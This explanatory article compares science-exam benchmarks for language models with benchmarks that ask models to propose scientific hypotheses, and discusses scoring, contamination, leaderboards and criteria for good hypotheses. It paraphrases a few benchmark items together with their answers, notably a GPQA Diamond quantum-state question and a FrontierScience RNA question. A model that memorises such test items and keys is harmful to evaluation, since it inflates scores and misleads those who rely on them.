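# Benchmarks for AI-generated scientific hypotheses, and how they differ from science exams

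## What a science exam asks and what a hypothesis task asks

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare artificial intelligence systems. Many benchmarks test large language models (LLMs, or "models"), which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. The usual benchmark in science is an exam with hundreds or thousands of questions, each with one answer fixed in advance. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

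A hypothesis is a testable claim, not yet established, that would explain an observation or predict a result. A hypothesis benchmark requires a model to propose such claims and then scores them. Scoring is the hard part because nobody can look up whether a new claim is true. Benchmark makers have to use a substitute for an exam's answer key, such as a published paper, a mechanism they hid in artificial data, a later experimental result, or the opinion of working scientists.

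### How the exams work

ScienceQA, introduced by Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) in *Learn to Explain*, contains 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school curricula, covering natural science, social science and language for grades 1 to 12. Nearly half (48.7%) come with an image. In one, a baby opens a cabinet door, and the model has to identify the force on the door as a pull. Most questions also come with a short lecture and a written explanation, because Lu and colleagues wanted models to learn to give reasons along with their answers.

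A score on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would earn. If every question had four options, guessing would earn 25%. On ScienceQA it would earn 39.83%, because many questions have fewer than four. Adults with at least a high school degree, whom Lu and colleagues recruited online, scored 88.4%. The best model the researchers tested, a version of GPT-3, scored 75.17%. A model that saw only the question text, without the options or the picture, scored 39.85%, no better than guessing, so the wording alone does not give the answers away.

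MMLU-Pro is mostly university material. It is based on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects on which the best models of early 2024 had nearly all stalled at 86% or 87%. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) removed the easy questions by running eight small models on MMLU and dropping every question that more than four of them got right, which cut 5,886 of the 13,937 questions. They also added problems from a website of worked solutions in science and engineering and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. They then had GPT-4-Turbo write six more wrong options for each question, raising the number of options from four to ten. The finished exam has 12,032 questions in 14 fields, including law and history as well as physics, chemistry and biology, so an overall score does not measure science alone.

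Wrong options are hard to write. Wang and colleagues had human experts review the options, with the model Gemini-1.5-Pro flagging suspicious ones, and found 2,266 cases in which a supposedly wrong option was right. The experts removed those, leaving an average of 9.47 options per question, with 17% of questions having fewer than ten. Random guessing therefore scores slightly more than 10%. A short program scores each reply by searching for "answer is" followed by a letter and comparing that letter with the key. If it finds no letter, it picks an option at random.

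MMLU-Pro's questions seem to need more reasoning than those in the original MMLU. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 tests, scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered straight away and 72.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. On the original MMLU, writing out its reasoning raised its score by only 1.5 points.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is smaller and harder. David Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 four-option questions that were meant to be too hard for a clever outsider to solve by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts got 34% right, despite spending more than half an hour on average with the web open, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. Evaluators mostly use GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that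 both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

One sample question on *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from the evaluation company Vals AI, concerns two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model has to choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the blur is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, which comes to a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Three of the options are far smaller than that, so the answer is the fourth, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts.

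The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to stay difficult after models had mastered older exams. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, submitted more than 70,000 questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Human reviewers saw only the 13,000 questions that several leading models had failed to answer correctly, and 2,500 remain in the final set. The first models tested scored below 10%, partly because the questions were selected this way.

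Only 24% of HLE is multiple choice. Those questions have five or more options each, according to the research group Epoch AI, so guessing would earn at most about 5% on the whole exam. On the other questions, the model must write a short exact answer. Because a correct answer can be written in different ways, Scale has another model, o3-mini, compare each reply with the key.

### Scores in late 2026

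GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models. As of September 1, 2026, Vals AI ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. The test has 198 questions, so less than two questions separate first from third, and the top seventeen models are within six questions of one another. Vals AI has archived the test and does not run it on new models. The highest score comes from another evaluation company, Artificial Analysis, whose *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

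Comparing such figures with the experts' 65%, as people often do, is misleading because the 65% covers all 448 questions. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers got right, so those checkers necessarily scored 100% on it. The models are clearly very good at GPQA, but these two numbers don't show how they compare with people on the same questions.

MMLU-Pro is in a similar state. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, leads Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* with 89.8%, and the next two entries both have 89.5%. Newer models have overtaken it on GPQA, so its lead on MMLU-Pro a year later most likely means that Artificial Analysis stopped running the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists neither exam among the tests in the current version of its combined index.

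HLE still partly separates the leading models. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the first model scores 54.8% and the second 46.5%, a gap larger than their margins of error of about two points either way. Places two to six range from 46.5% to 44.3%, with overlapping margins, and tenth place is at 36.2%. An earlier list, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, leaves out the questions with images and has closer scores, with Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%.

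This may not last long. The leading models gained 30 percentage points on HLE in a single year, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. The Center for AI Safety already maintains a successor, HLE-Rolling, whose release of September 17, 2026 replaces some easy questions with harder ones. It is meant to take over when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where mistakes in the questions and answer key limit scores more than the models' lack of knowledge does. Artificial Analysis has moved its index to HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

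The science part of that index now consists of research workflows that a model carries out on a computer and research-level physics problems. These differ greatly from ScienceQA, but someone still wrote a check for each one beforehand. Scale Labs says a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on questions with known answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

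### One phenomenon, written twice

An invented case makes the difference concrete. Barley beside a lit road flowers about eight days before barley in the middle of the same field. As an exam item, this might read:

> Barley flowers sooner when days are long. Barley beside a road with street lamps flowers eight days before the rest of the field. What is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) The lamps lengthen the day that the plants sense.
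> (B) The lamps give enough light for much faster growth.
> (C) The lamps drive away insects that delay flowering.
> (D) The lamps dry out the soil.

The key is A. Anyone who remembers the chapter on day length needs a few seconds, and the first sentence nearly hands over the answer to everybody else. The same field as a hypothesis task (also invented) might read:

> For two years, barley within ten metres of a road has flowered about eight days before barley in the middle of the same field. Street lamps along the road burn until midnight. Nights beside the road are half a degree warmer than in mid-field. Road salt reaches the first ten metres of soil each winter. In the third spring the lamps failed for three weeks, and the gap shrank to five days. Propose up to five explanations. For each, describe an experiment that could show it is wrong.

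Day length is still a good answer, but it may be incomplete. Perhaps the gap shrank by only three days because the lamps were dark for only part of the season. Warmth or salt may also explain part of the gap. A farmer might think of the tractors that turn at the edge of the field and pack down the soil, which the observations do not mention. The request also requires a model to say what would count against each idea, which is one of several things people want from a good hypothesis.

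A benchmark's ground truth is whatever it treats as correct when it scores an output. The exam item's ground truth is the letter A, but for the open task somebody has to supply one. Suppose that in March 2026 a plant scientist published a paper (invented, like the rest) reporting experiments in which light and warmth both made plants flower earlier. The makers of a benchmark could use that finding as their reference hypothesis, which is the published hypothesis they compare a model's proposals with.

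A program can't make this comparison by matching letters, because a model might state the paper's claim in other words, such as "artificial light at dusk and a milder microclimate jointly advance flowering". So benchmark makers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the output of other models. HLE uses one too, but only to decide whether two short answers agree. In the barley example, the judge has to decide whether two explanations mean the same thing, and how much credit to give a model that identified the light but not the warmth. A model that proposed salt would get no credit, even though the scientist never tested salt and the idea might be right.

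Contamination is the presence of test material, or of the answer, in a model's training data. It is a problem for exams, and HLE keeps a private set of questions partly to detect it. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones. Contamination is worse for a hypothesis task, because a model trained on the March paper can repeat its finding and appear to have worked it out.

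The usual protection is to use papers published after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in December 2025 cannot have been trained on a paper from March 2026, though its training data may include an earlier draft or the summary of a conference talk. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 may well have been trained on the paper itself. The same task can therefore be a fair test of one model and useless for another, and it becomes less useful as new models are released. The answer can also appear in the prompt or in documents the model retrieves while it works, which is called leakage. The first sentence of the exam item, about barley and long days, would be leakage if it appeared in the open task.

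### Counting the right answers

Accuracy is enough to score an exam with one right answer per question. An open task may have several right answers, and a model may offer several proposals, so benchmark makers often report precision, the share of proposals that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the model found.

Suppose that experts accept four explanations for the early barley, and that a model proposes five, two of which are on the experts' list. Its precision is 2/5, or 0.40, and its recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

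F1 = 2 × (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot score well just by listing many explanations. If it listed fifty, including all four accepted ones, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.08. The ordinary average of those is 0.54, but the F1 score is 0.15. However, precision counts every proposal outside the experts' list as wrong, including correct ones the experts had not thought of. This hardly matters on an exam, where the list is complete, but it penalises new ideas in a test meant to find them.

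When a benchmark ranks hypotheses from best to worst, its makers can use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings agree, such as an LLM judge's and a panel of agronomists' rankings of the same ten hypotheses. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

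## What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Scoring 95% on GPQA Diamond is impressive, but the people who wrote the questions had already done part of a scientist's work. The invented case of the barley beside a lit road shows how large that part is.

### What the exam's writers have already done

An exam score doesn't show whether a model can find a good problem or pick out the facts that matter to it. If a question asks why barley flowered eight days early, someone has already noticed the early flowering and decided it was worth explaining. The question writer has usually sorted the facts too. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of new olympiad-style questions for OpenAI, required each question to contain all the variables, units and information that its answer uses. A researcher's notes on the barley may include irrelevant facts and lack the one that matters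 most.

A multiple-choice exam also includes the right answer among its options. In the GPQA question about two quantum states, one rough estimate rules out three of the four options, leaving the correct one. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam have no options, which makes them harder, but a test-taker can still assume that each has one short answer and contains enough information to reach it. Anyone explaining the barley has to think up the possible explanations and can't know whether the true one is among them.

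Exams also leave out whatever specialists still argue about, because a question is included only if reviewers agree on its answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses unsolved problems in the theoretical sciences because the expected results in older tests were already available when the tasks were written. In an active field, two papers may contradict each other, or a widely cited measurement may be wrong. An exam gives no practice in weighing such evidence, and a candidate who rightly doubts the textbook loses the mark.

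Exam questions also end after one answer. If a plant scientist suspected the lamps, she would switch them off for a season, look at the plants, and perhaps give up the idea. A model taking an exam never chooses an experiment or interprets a disappointing result.

Finally, a guess is free. On a ten-option question a blind guess earns 0.1 marks on average and a blank earns nothing, so the best policy is always to answer. Examiners who want to stop this can deduct marks for wrong answers. With *n* options the deduction that makes guessing worthless is 1/(*n* − 1), which for ten options gives

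0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × (1/9) = 0

Plain accuracy has no such deduction, and it hides large differences between models. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly wrong answers and refusals. It shows how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one anyway. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, the rate was 85.53% for GPT-5.5, 49.87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. An ordinary exam gives zero for both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", but in a laboratory the wrong answer may lead somebody to waste a year on experiments.

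Exam scores could still predict research ability, even though exams leave out some of the skills involved, if models that do well on exams also tend to do well at research. Several teams have tried to measure whether they do.

### Scientific Discovery Evaluation

The fullest attempt is Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), which Song, Lu and colleagues published in December 2025 in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. The team came from Deep Principle, a Hangzhou company that uses AI in science, and from several dozen universities and other institutions. SDE tested models on both questions and small research projects so that the two results could be compared.

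Panels of specialists broke projects that interested them into recurring pieces of work, which Song and colleagues call scenarios. Examples include working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum and choosing a gene-editing design. For each scenario, the panels converted entries from open datasets into questions where they could, and wrote their own where no dataset existed. They kept only the questions they agreed were valid and correct, which left 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios.

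| Field | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 0.71 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 0.60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Materials science | 486 | 0.75 | GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 0.60 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, 11 points higher than in its best field. The field scores hide a lot of variation. GPT-5 got 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on reading a molecule's structure from a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. Each field score is an unweighted average of its scenarios, so in chemistry, five questions about infrared spectra count as much as 58 about molecular properties. One lucky answer on the infrared questions raises that scenario's score by 20 points.

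Letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not help much. Going from medium to high effort changed its score from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology, 0.74 to 0.75 in materials and 0.58 to 0.60 in physics. Chemistry rose more, from 0.53 to 0.60. Models from different companies also tended to miss the same questions. On 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals, the leading models from four companies all made the same mistake on four. Song and colleagues suspect that similar training data is the cause. They also collected the two questions in each scenario that the top models most often got wrong, 86 in all, and nearly every model scored below 0.12 on them. Low scores are expected on questions chosen because models missed them, though the expensive GPT-5-pro correctly answered nine that no other model could.

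The eight projects are closer to research. In each, a model proposes candidates, such as protein sequences, crystals, sets of genes to disturb, or equations that fit some data. A computer program scores them, and the model uses the scores to propose more. After every round, Song and colleagues kept the best candidates and had the model alter them, combine them or add new ones, until the search stopped improving or reached its set limit. They call each candidate a hypothesis. This is a fair use of the word, since a program can test the claim that a given molecule has a given property, but such a claim is narrower than an explanation of why something happens.

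In one project, models had to find the transition metal complex with the highest polarisability among 1.37 million candidates. These complexes consist of a metal atom with attached molecules called ligands, and the most polarisable is the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily. No model did well on the questions about such complexes, which covered topics like the metal's charge and how its electrons pair up. Yet GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found the best complex within 100 proposals. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

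Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because the models saw computed polarisabilities after every round and could follow the trend. Polarisability generally grows with the size of a molecule, so even a crude rule like "try something bigger" would have led them in the right direction. Song and colleagues conclude that a model can do without exact knowledge of how structure determines properties if it can tell which direction is promising. That seems right for this kind of search, but it is less certain for problems where each test takes a month at the bench and running a hundred is impractical. The models differed more on a harder version of the task, which also took account of the gap between two electron energy levels. DeepSeek-R1 found good complexes across the whole range of trade-offs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed mostly in one region and depended heavily on its starting set.

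The pattern was reversed for planning multi-step synthesis, where chemists work backwards, step by step, from the molecule they want to make to ingredients they can buy. Top models scored highly on questions about single steps and reaction mechanisms. But when they planned whole routes, they often proposed invalid molecules or reactions and did no better than older specialised programs. The best language model on this project was GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5 and does not reason at length before answering.

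Part of the explanation may be that errors compound across steps. If a planner gets each step right 85% of the time, and the steps are independent, a six-step route comes out right with probability 0.85⁶, or about 38%. The same planner would score 85% on an exam of single steps. Compounding can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proposed longer routes than the other models did, and GPT-5 wrote more invalid molecules within routes than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-5 handled the same notation well elsewhere.

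Results on the other six projects mostly matched the question scores. Models that were good at predicting molecular properties were good at improving molecules, and most models that did badly on condensed matter physics questions failed to beat an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on a project from that area. The two exceptions show that question scores can be a poor guide to performance on a particular project, but with only eight projects and four models in most comparisons, the sample is too small to measure how often this happens. The best model also varied by project. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly behind on the questions but finished in the top two on nearly every project where reasoning helped.

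All of these models date from 2025. The closest later evidence comes from *SciDesignBench* (2026), whose 520 tasks in 14 scientific domains also require a model to propose a design that meets stated targets. The seven models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored far below the maximum, and no company's models led throughout. Most failures were scientific errors rather than badly formatted replies. Performance was therefore still uneven in March 2026, as it had been on SDE, at least on tasks of this type.

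### Olympiad problems and research problems

FrontierScience compares two kinds of question while keeping at least part of the exam format. Forty-two former medallists and national team coaches from the international science olympiads wrote the Olympiad set, and 45 scientists wrote the Research set. The public version has 100 Olympiad and 60 Research problems.

An Olympiad problem has a short answer. In one, cells treated with a drug make a shortened RNA from a certain gene, and adding a second drug mostly restores the full length. The model has to name the process responsible, which is how fast the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the gene. A Research problem is meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours. One concerns a plasma, a gas of charged particles, whose electrons are hotter in one direction than in another. The model must derive an equation for waves crossing the magnetic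 field, simplify it for a cold plasma, and find the condition under which the waves become unstable. GPT-5 marks each Research answer on a ten-point rubric that gives credit for particular steps, and seven points or more counts as a success.

GPT-5.2, the best model in the first tests, scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. OpenAI had reported 92% for it on GPQA. Some of this drop comes from how the test works, so the three scores don't show how much ability falls as questions get closer to research. A reply worth six and a half points out of ten counts as zero, so a model that scores 25% could have a much higher average mark. Writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's own models solved, which lowers those models' scores. Wang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how a good physicist would score on the chemistry problems, or even on physics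 problems outside their specialty.

The two sets can still rank models differently, which is more informative than the size of the drop. On the Research set, GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, its successor. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, which collects published results, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20%, behind GPT-5.2 at 25.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3%. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro tops Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking. It also scored 29.45 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, slightly above the best human contestant, according to *ScienceArena* (2026), a benchmark made from recent olympiads.

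This evidence is weak. On a 60-problem test, five percentage points is three problems, and a tracker combines results from teams that ran the test in different ways. The olympiad paper was public before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, so its solutions may have been in the training data. The top Research scores have also risen since the first tests. Wizwand lists Seed-2.0-Pro at 33.4%, and another tracker, LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*, lists Muse Spark at 38.3%, a figure reported by the model's developer, Meta.

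OpenAI notes that its FrontierScience questions mostly test the reasoning needed to finish a task somebody else has set, and leave out much of the work of proposing new directions and hypotheses, which is a large part of research.

*FrontierPhysics*, a newer physics benchmark, gives the model even less of the help that an exam provides. Forty-two physicists turned their own research projects into its 56 tasks. Each project had taken at least two weeks, and the average was about 270 days. The prompt resembles the instructions a professor might give at the start of a project. The model works as an agent, so it can run programs, search the literature and act over many steps before submitting numerical results and a written paper. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement that the task's author marked as essential.

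*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models three times on each task, and no configuration passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). One of the models was GPT-6 Astra, which gets nearly every GPQA Diamond question right. The all-or-nothing pass mark makes the figure look harsh, and the tasks still differ from open research because someone has already chosen the problem and knows the result. But the paper's review of all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that its main weaknesses were loose reasoning and a lack of specialist intuition. Missing physics knowledge and errors in carrying out the work mattered less. This is the most direct support in this section for the view that models can get nearly everything right on a knowledge exam while research remains difficult for them.

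The non-profit research institute Ai2 reported in its *AstaBench update spring 2026* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.0% on a suite of scientific research tasks, and that agents had made large but uneven gains over the previous year.

### Ideas and general ability

SDE and FrontierScience both have right answers of some sort, but LiveIdeaBench has none. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave more than 40 models one scientific keyword at a time, from a set of 1,180 across 22 fields, and asked for ideas of up to 100 words.

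LiveIdeaBench follows the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who distinguished convergent thinking (finding the best answer to a well-defined problem) from divergent thinking (producing many different answers to an open one). Exams test convergent thinking. A panel of ten leading models scored LiveIdeaBench's ideas from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity, with at least three judges for each idea. A judge also compared the ideas a model had produced from the same keyword, giving the lowest grade if they were essentially the same and the highest if they were different ideas about different problems. The last component, flexibility, is the model's 30th percentile score across keywords, so a model that does well in chemistry but badly elsewhere gets a low flexibility score.

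Ruan and colleagues compared the results with LiveBench, a test of general abilities such as reasoning, coding and mathematics. The correlation was 0.357, so differences in general ability accounted for about 13% of the variation in idea scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, came first on LiveBench and also did well on ideas. QwQ-32B-preview came fourth from last on LiveBench but was about as good at ideas, ranking eighth of 41 models. In contrast, o3-mini-high did well on LiveBench but was mediocre on ideas.

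The number's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.022 to 0.621, so the true relation could be anywhere from almost absent to fairly strong. LiveBench also isn't a science exam, and GPQA scores might correlate with idea scores more or less strongly than LiveBench scores do.

The larger doubt is that the judges may share a bias. Each model's average covers thousands of ideas, so random marking errors mostly cancel out, but a shared bias would not. If the panel favors fluent and unusual-sounding proposals, the benchmark measures skill at writing those, and there is no reason to expect that skill to track general ability. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that judge models may be too agreeable, which squeezes the scores together, and may misjudge ideas outside their knowledge. They compared the panel with human experts in one area, partial differential equations. The agreement was encouraging, especially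 on originality, but they did not test whether any of the ideas were true.

A result from Google seems at first to suggest that multiple-choice scores track the quality of hypotheses. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of cooperating agents built on the Gemini models, proposes and refines hypotheses, some of which biologists have tested in the laboratory. It compares its proposals in pairs through simulated scientific debates and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess, based on its wins and losses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high rating meant a good proposal, and found that ratings rose together with accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA Diamond.

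The experiment did not test whether models that do well on GPQA also produce better hypotheses, though people sometimes read it that way. The researchers gave Co-Scientist GPQA questions as research goals, grouped its answers by rating, and counted how many in each group matched the answer key. Higher-rated groups contained more correct answers, and taking the top-rated answer to each question gave 78.4% accuracy. Higher-ranked answers were also more often right within single questions, so the pattern did not arise merely because easy questions attract high ratings. The comparison covers only one system's answers to exam questions, and it shows that the system's ratings often distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

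The same paper reports a less quoted but more relevant result. The team made a second test from 200 papers that appeared on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, after the underlying model's knowledge cutoff. Co-Scientist had to arrive at each paper's hypothesis without access to the paper. The team then measured how well the system's own review scores separated correct proposals from incorrect ones. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct proposal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

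On GPQA, the AUC was 0.629 for ordinary reviews and 0.634 for reviews with extra guidance from another agent. On the bioRxiv hypotheses, it was 0.521 and 0.597. The system was modestly good at spotting its own right answers on the exam, but close to guessing on hypotheses without the extra guidance. These results come from one pair of tests with one model, Gemini Flash 2.5, and the hypothesis test used only 600 proposals, but they are still a reason not to assume that a rating that works on exam answers works equally well on research ideas.

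### Harder questions or a different skill

Song and colleagues' main comparison, 0.60 to 0.75 on SDE against 0.86 on GPQA Diamond, has an obvious weakness as evidence against exams, because SDE is an exam too. Its questions are multiple choice or short answer, a program checks most answers against a key, and the panels took some questions from existing benchmarks, including GPQA. Each question states the problem, has a settled answer and ends after one turn. The lower scores on SDE can't be due to the format, because the format is largely the same.

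The simplest explanation for the gap in scores is that SDE's questions are harder or more specialised. Scores on other exams differ by much more. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam is some 40 points below the best on GPQA Diamond, and that doesn't prove that Humanity's Last Exam measures discovery. SDE's questions may well be more relevant to a working chemist, which would make it a better exam, but a gap between scores on two exams can't show that exams miss something.

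Some of SDE's questions may also be unfair to a model working without software. Song and colleagues say that working out the charge and spin state of a metal complex from its structure alone is practically impossible even for human experts without tools. Models failed questions of this kind, yet found the best of 1.37 million complexes in a project where they had a program to compute polarisability. The difference between the two results may therefore have more to do with access to software than with the difference between exams and discovery. The comparison also rests on only 18 questions, ten on the properties of metal complexes and eight on redox potentials, which measure how readily a substance gains electrons.

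Low scores can also come from faults in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to review the answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks. On three benchmarks made from public exercises, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 supposed errors to a flawed question, a wrong key or a bad grader. One grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark of condensed matter theory.

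The first of these gains may overstate the model's ability. For Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and dropped the flawed ones, which left 116 of 202 questions. Even with no new correct answers, the smaller total would have raised the score to about 82%. Flawed questions that the model had got "right" stayed in. The condensed matter result is stronger because the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. Either way, a score in the fifties on a hard exam may reflect flaws in the exam more than the model's ability, and SDE's reviewers, like those of Humanity's Last Exam, will have missed some errors.

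The better evidence against relying on exam scores comes from cases where model rankings change, or where models succeed at parts of a task but fail at the whole. These are the synthesis routes, QwQ-32B-preview's ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's failures in long physics projects. Each has its own weakness as evidence, but question difficulty doesn't explain them so easily. If research tasks were merely a harder exam, GPT-4o would not have beaten GPT-5 at planning syntheses.

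Defenders of exams reasonably argue that nobody discovers much in a field they don't know. *OpenProblemBench* likewise describes what older tests measure as "demanding prerequisites for research". A model that fails basic questions on day length is unlikely to have a useful new idea about barley. Ansari and colleagues point out that models have also helped to resolve longstanding conjectures in mathematics. The reasoning that lets models pass exams probably contributed to those results.

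If knowledge is a precondition for discovery, a low exam score is a reason to expect failure, but a high score rules out only lack of knowledge as a cause. Similarly, the threshold theory of human creativity holds that intelligence is necessary for creative work but matters less and less above a certain level. Ruan and colleagues review the studies and find the evidence mixed, with some recent work favouring a steady relation and no threshold. Nearly all models now pass, and the leading ones score almost the same on GPQA Diamond, so the exam can no longer help a laboratory choose between them, regardless of how its scores once related to discovery.

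## What a hypothesis benchmark has to measure

A laboratory that wants ideas from a model has to know what makes an idea good, but designers of hypothesis-generating systems have often skipped that question. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed such systems and found that their designers had copied the form of a hypothesis from the layout of papers, datasets or databases, and that none had justified that form by what a hypothesis has to achieve.

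### What a hypothesis is for

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term "abduction" for the reasoning that produces explanatory hypotheses. Someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if a certain claim were true, and so has reason to suspect that the claim is true. For example, barley that flowers eight days early is surprising, but it would not be if street lamps were lengthening its day, so there is reason to suspect the lamps.

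Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that nobody could get a new idea from Peirce's pattern of abduction, because the idea already appears in the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he also rejected the reading that abduction picks out the ideas that deserve a test, because any fact may have infinitely many possible explanations and the pattern would let them all through. Whatever Peirce meant, coming up with explanations and choosing among them are separate abilities, and a benchmark can measure one while missing the other.

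In *On the Justification of Abduction* and neighbouring parts of a 1902 grant application, Peirce accepted that any hypothesis that explains the facts is justified, but he wanted researchers to choose one suited to experiment. He thought this choice was largely a matter of economy, and called the art of discovery "purely a question of economics".

A hypothesis should explain existing observations and identify a next experiment that is worth its cost. To explain observations, it has to fit the evidence and be true. To guide an experiment, it has to be testable and specific. The experiment is worth its cost only if the result would be new and would matter to someone.

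### Judging a single hypothesis

Grounding means that a hypothesis fits the evidence the model received and relies on no invented facts. A judge can check the fit one observation at a time. Road salt might account for the barley's eight-day lead, but it doesn't explain why the lead shrank to five days in the spring when the lamps failed. Lin and colleagues use a stricter standard from the philosopher Carl Hempel, under which the observation must follow logically from general laws and the particular circumstances. Few hypotheses in biology would meet it, but trying to meet it makes a model write out steps it would otherwise skip. Invented facts need a separate check. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that a single invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole report.

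Correctness is whether the hypothesis is true, which usually nobody knows at the time of scoring. Peirce noticed that a scientist can wait five centuries for a verdict as a member of the scientific community, but as an investigator must decide by the next morning whether to act on the idea. A benchmark can likewise wait for evidence or estimate how likely the hypothesis is to be true. That estimate is the hypothesis's plausibility, and the benchmark should report it under that name. The survey in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) did this well by asking scientists to rate a hypothesis's probability separately from its novelty and its feasibility. When a hypothesis is about a dataset, a benchmark can also check mechanically whether it predicts cases the model hasn't seen.

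People mostly associate the logical side of testability with Karl Popper. No number of early-flowering fields can prove a general law about barley, but one well-run contrary trial can count heavily against it. Popper therefore held that a scientific claim must rule something out, and he used this requirement to tell science from everything else, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists as the problem of demarcation. Peirce had taken a similar line in *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), where he held that a hypothesis that yields no verifiable predictions is at best a convenient way of thinking. Neither view requires anyone to observe the hypothesised thing directly, as long as it has observable consequences.

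A benchmark also has to measure whether researchers could test the hypothesis in practice. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) asks for observations that researchers can obtain ethically, safely and at proportionate cost, and that would come out differently under competing explanations. Switching off the lamps separates the lamplight explanation from the salt explanation, but not from the idea that lamps attract insects that damage the plants. The lamplight and insect explanations both predict that the gap will close in the dark. A benchmark can ask the model for an experiment and for the result that would count against its idea, then have a specialist judge whether a rival idea predicts the same result.

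Specificity is how precisely a hypothesis states its variables, the direction and size of the effect, and the conditions under which it holds. "The road affects flowering" specifies almost nothing, while "Lamplight in the three hours after dusk makes barley flower five to eight days earlier where nights stay above 6 °C" specifies all four. *DeepInnovator* (2026) sets a sensible standard, that a hypothesis should have enough detail for a competent researcher to design an experiment with little ambiguity.

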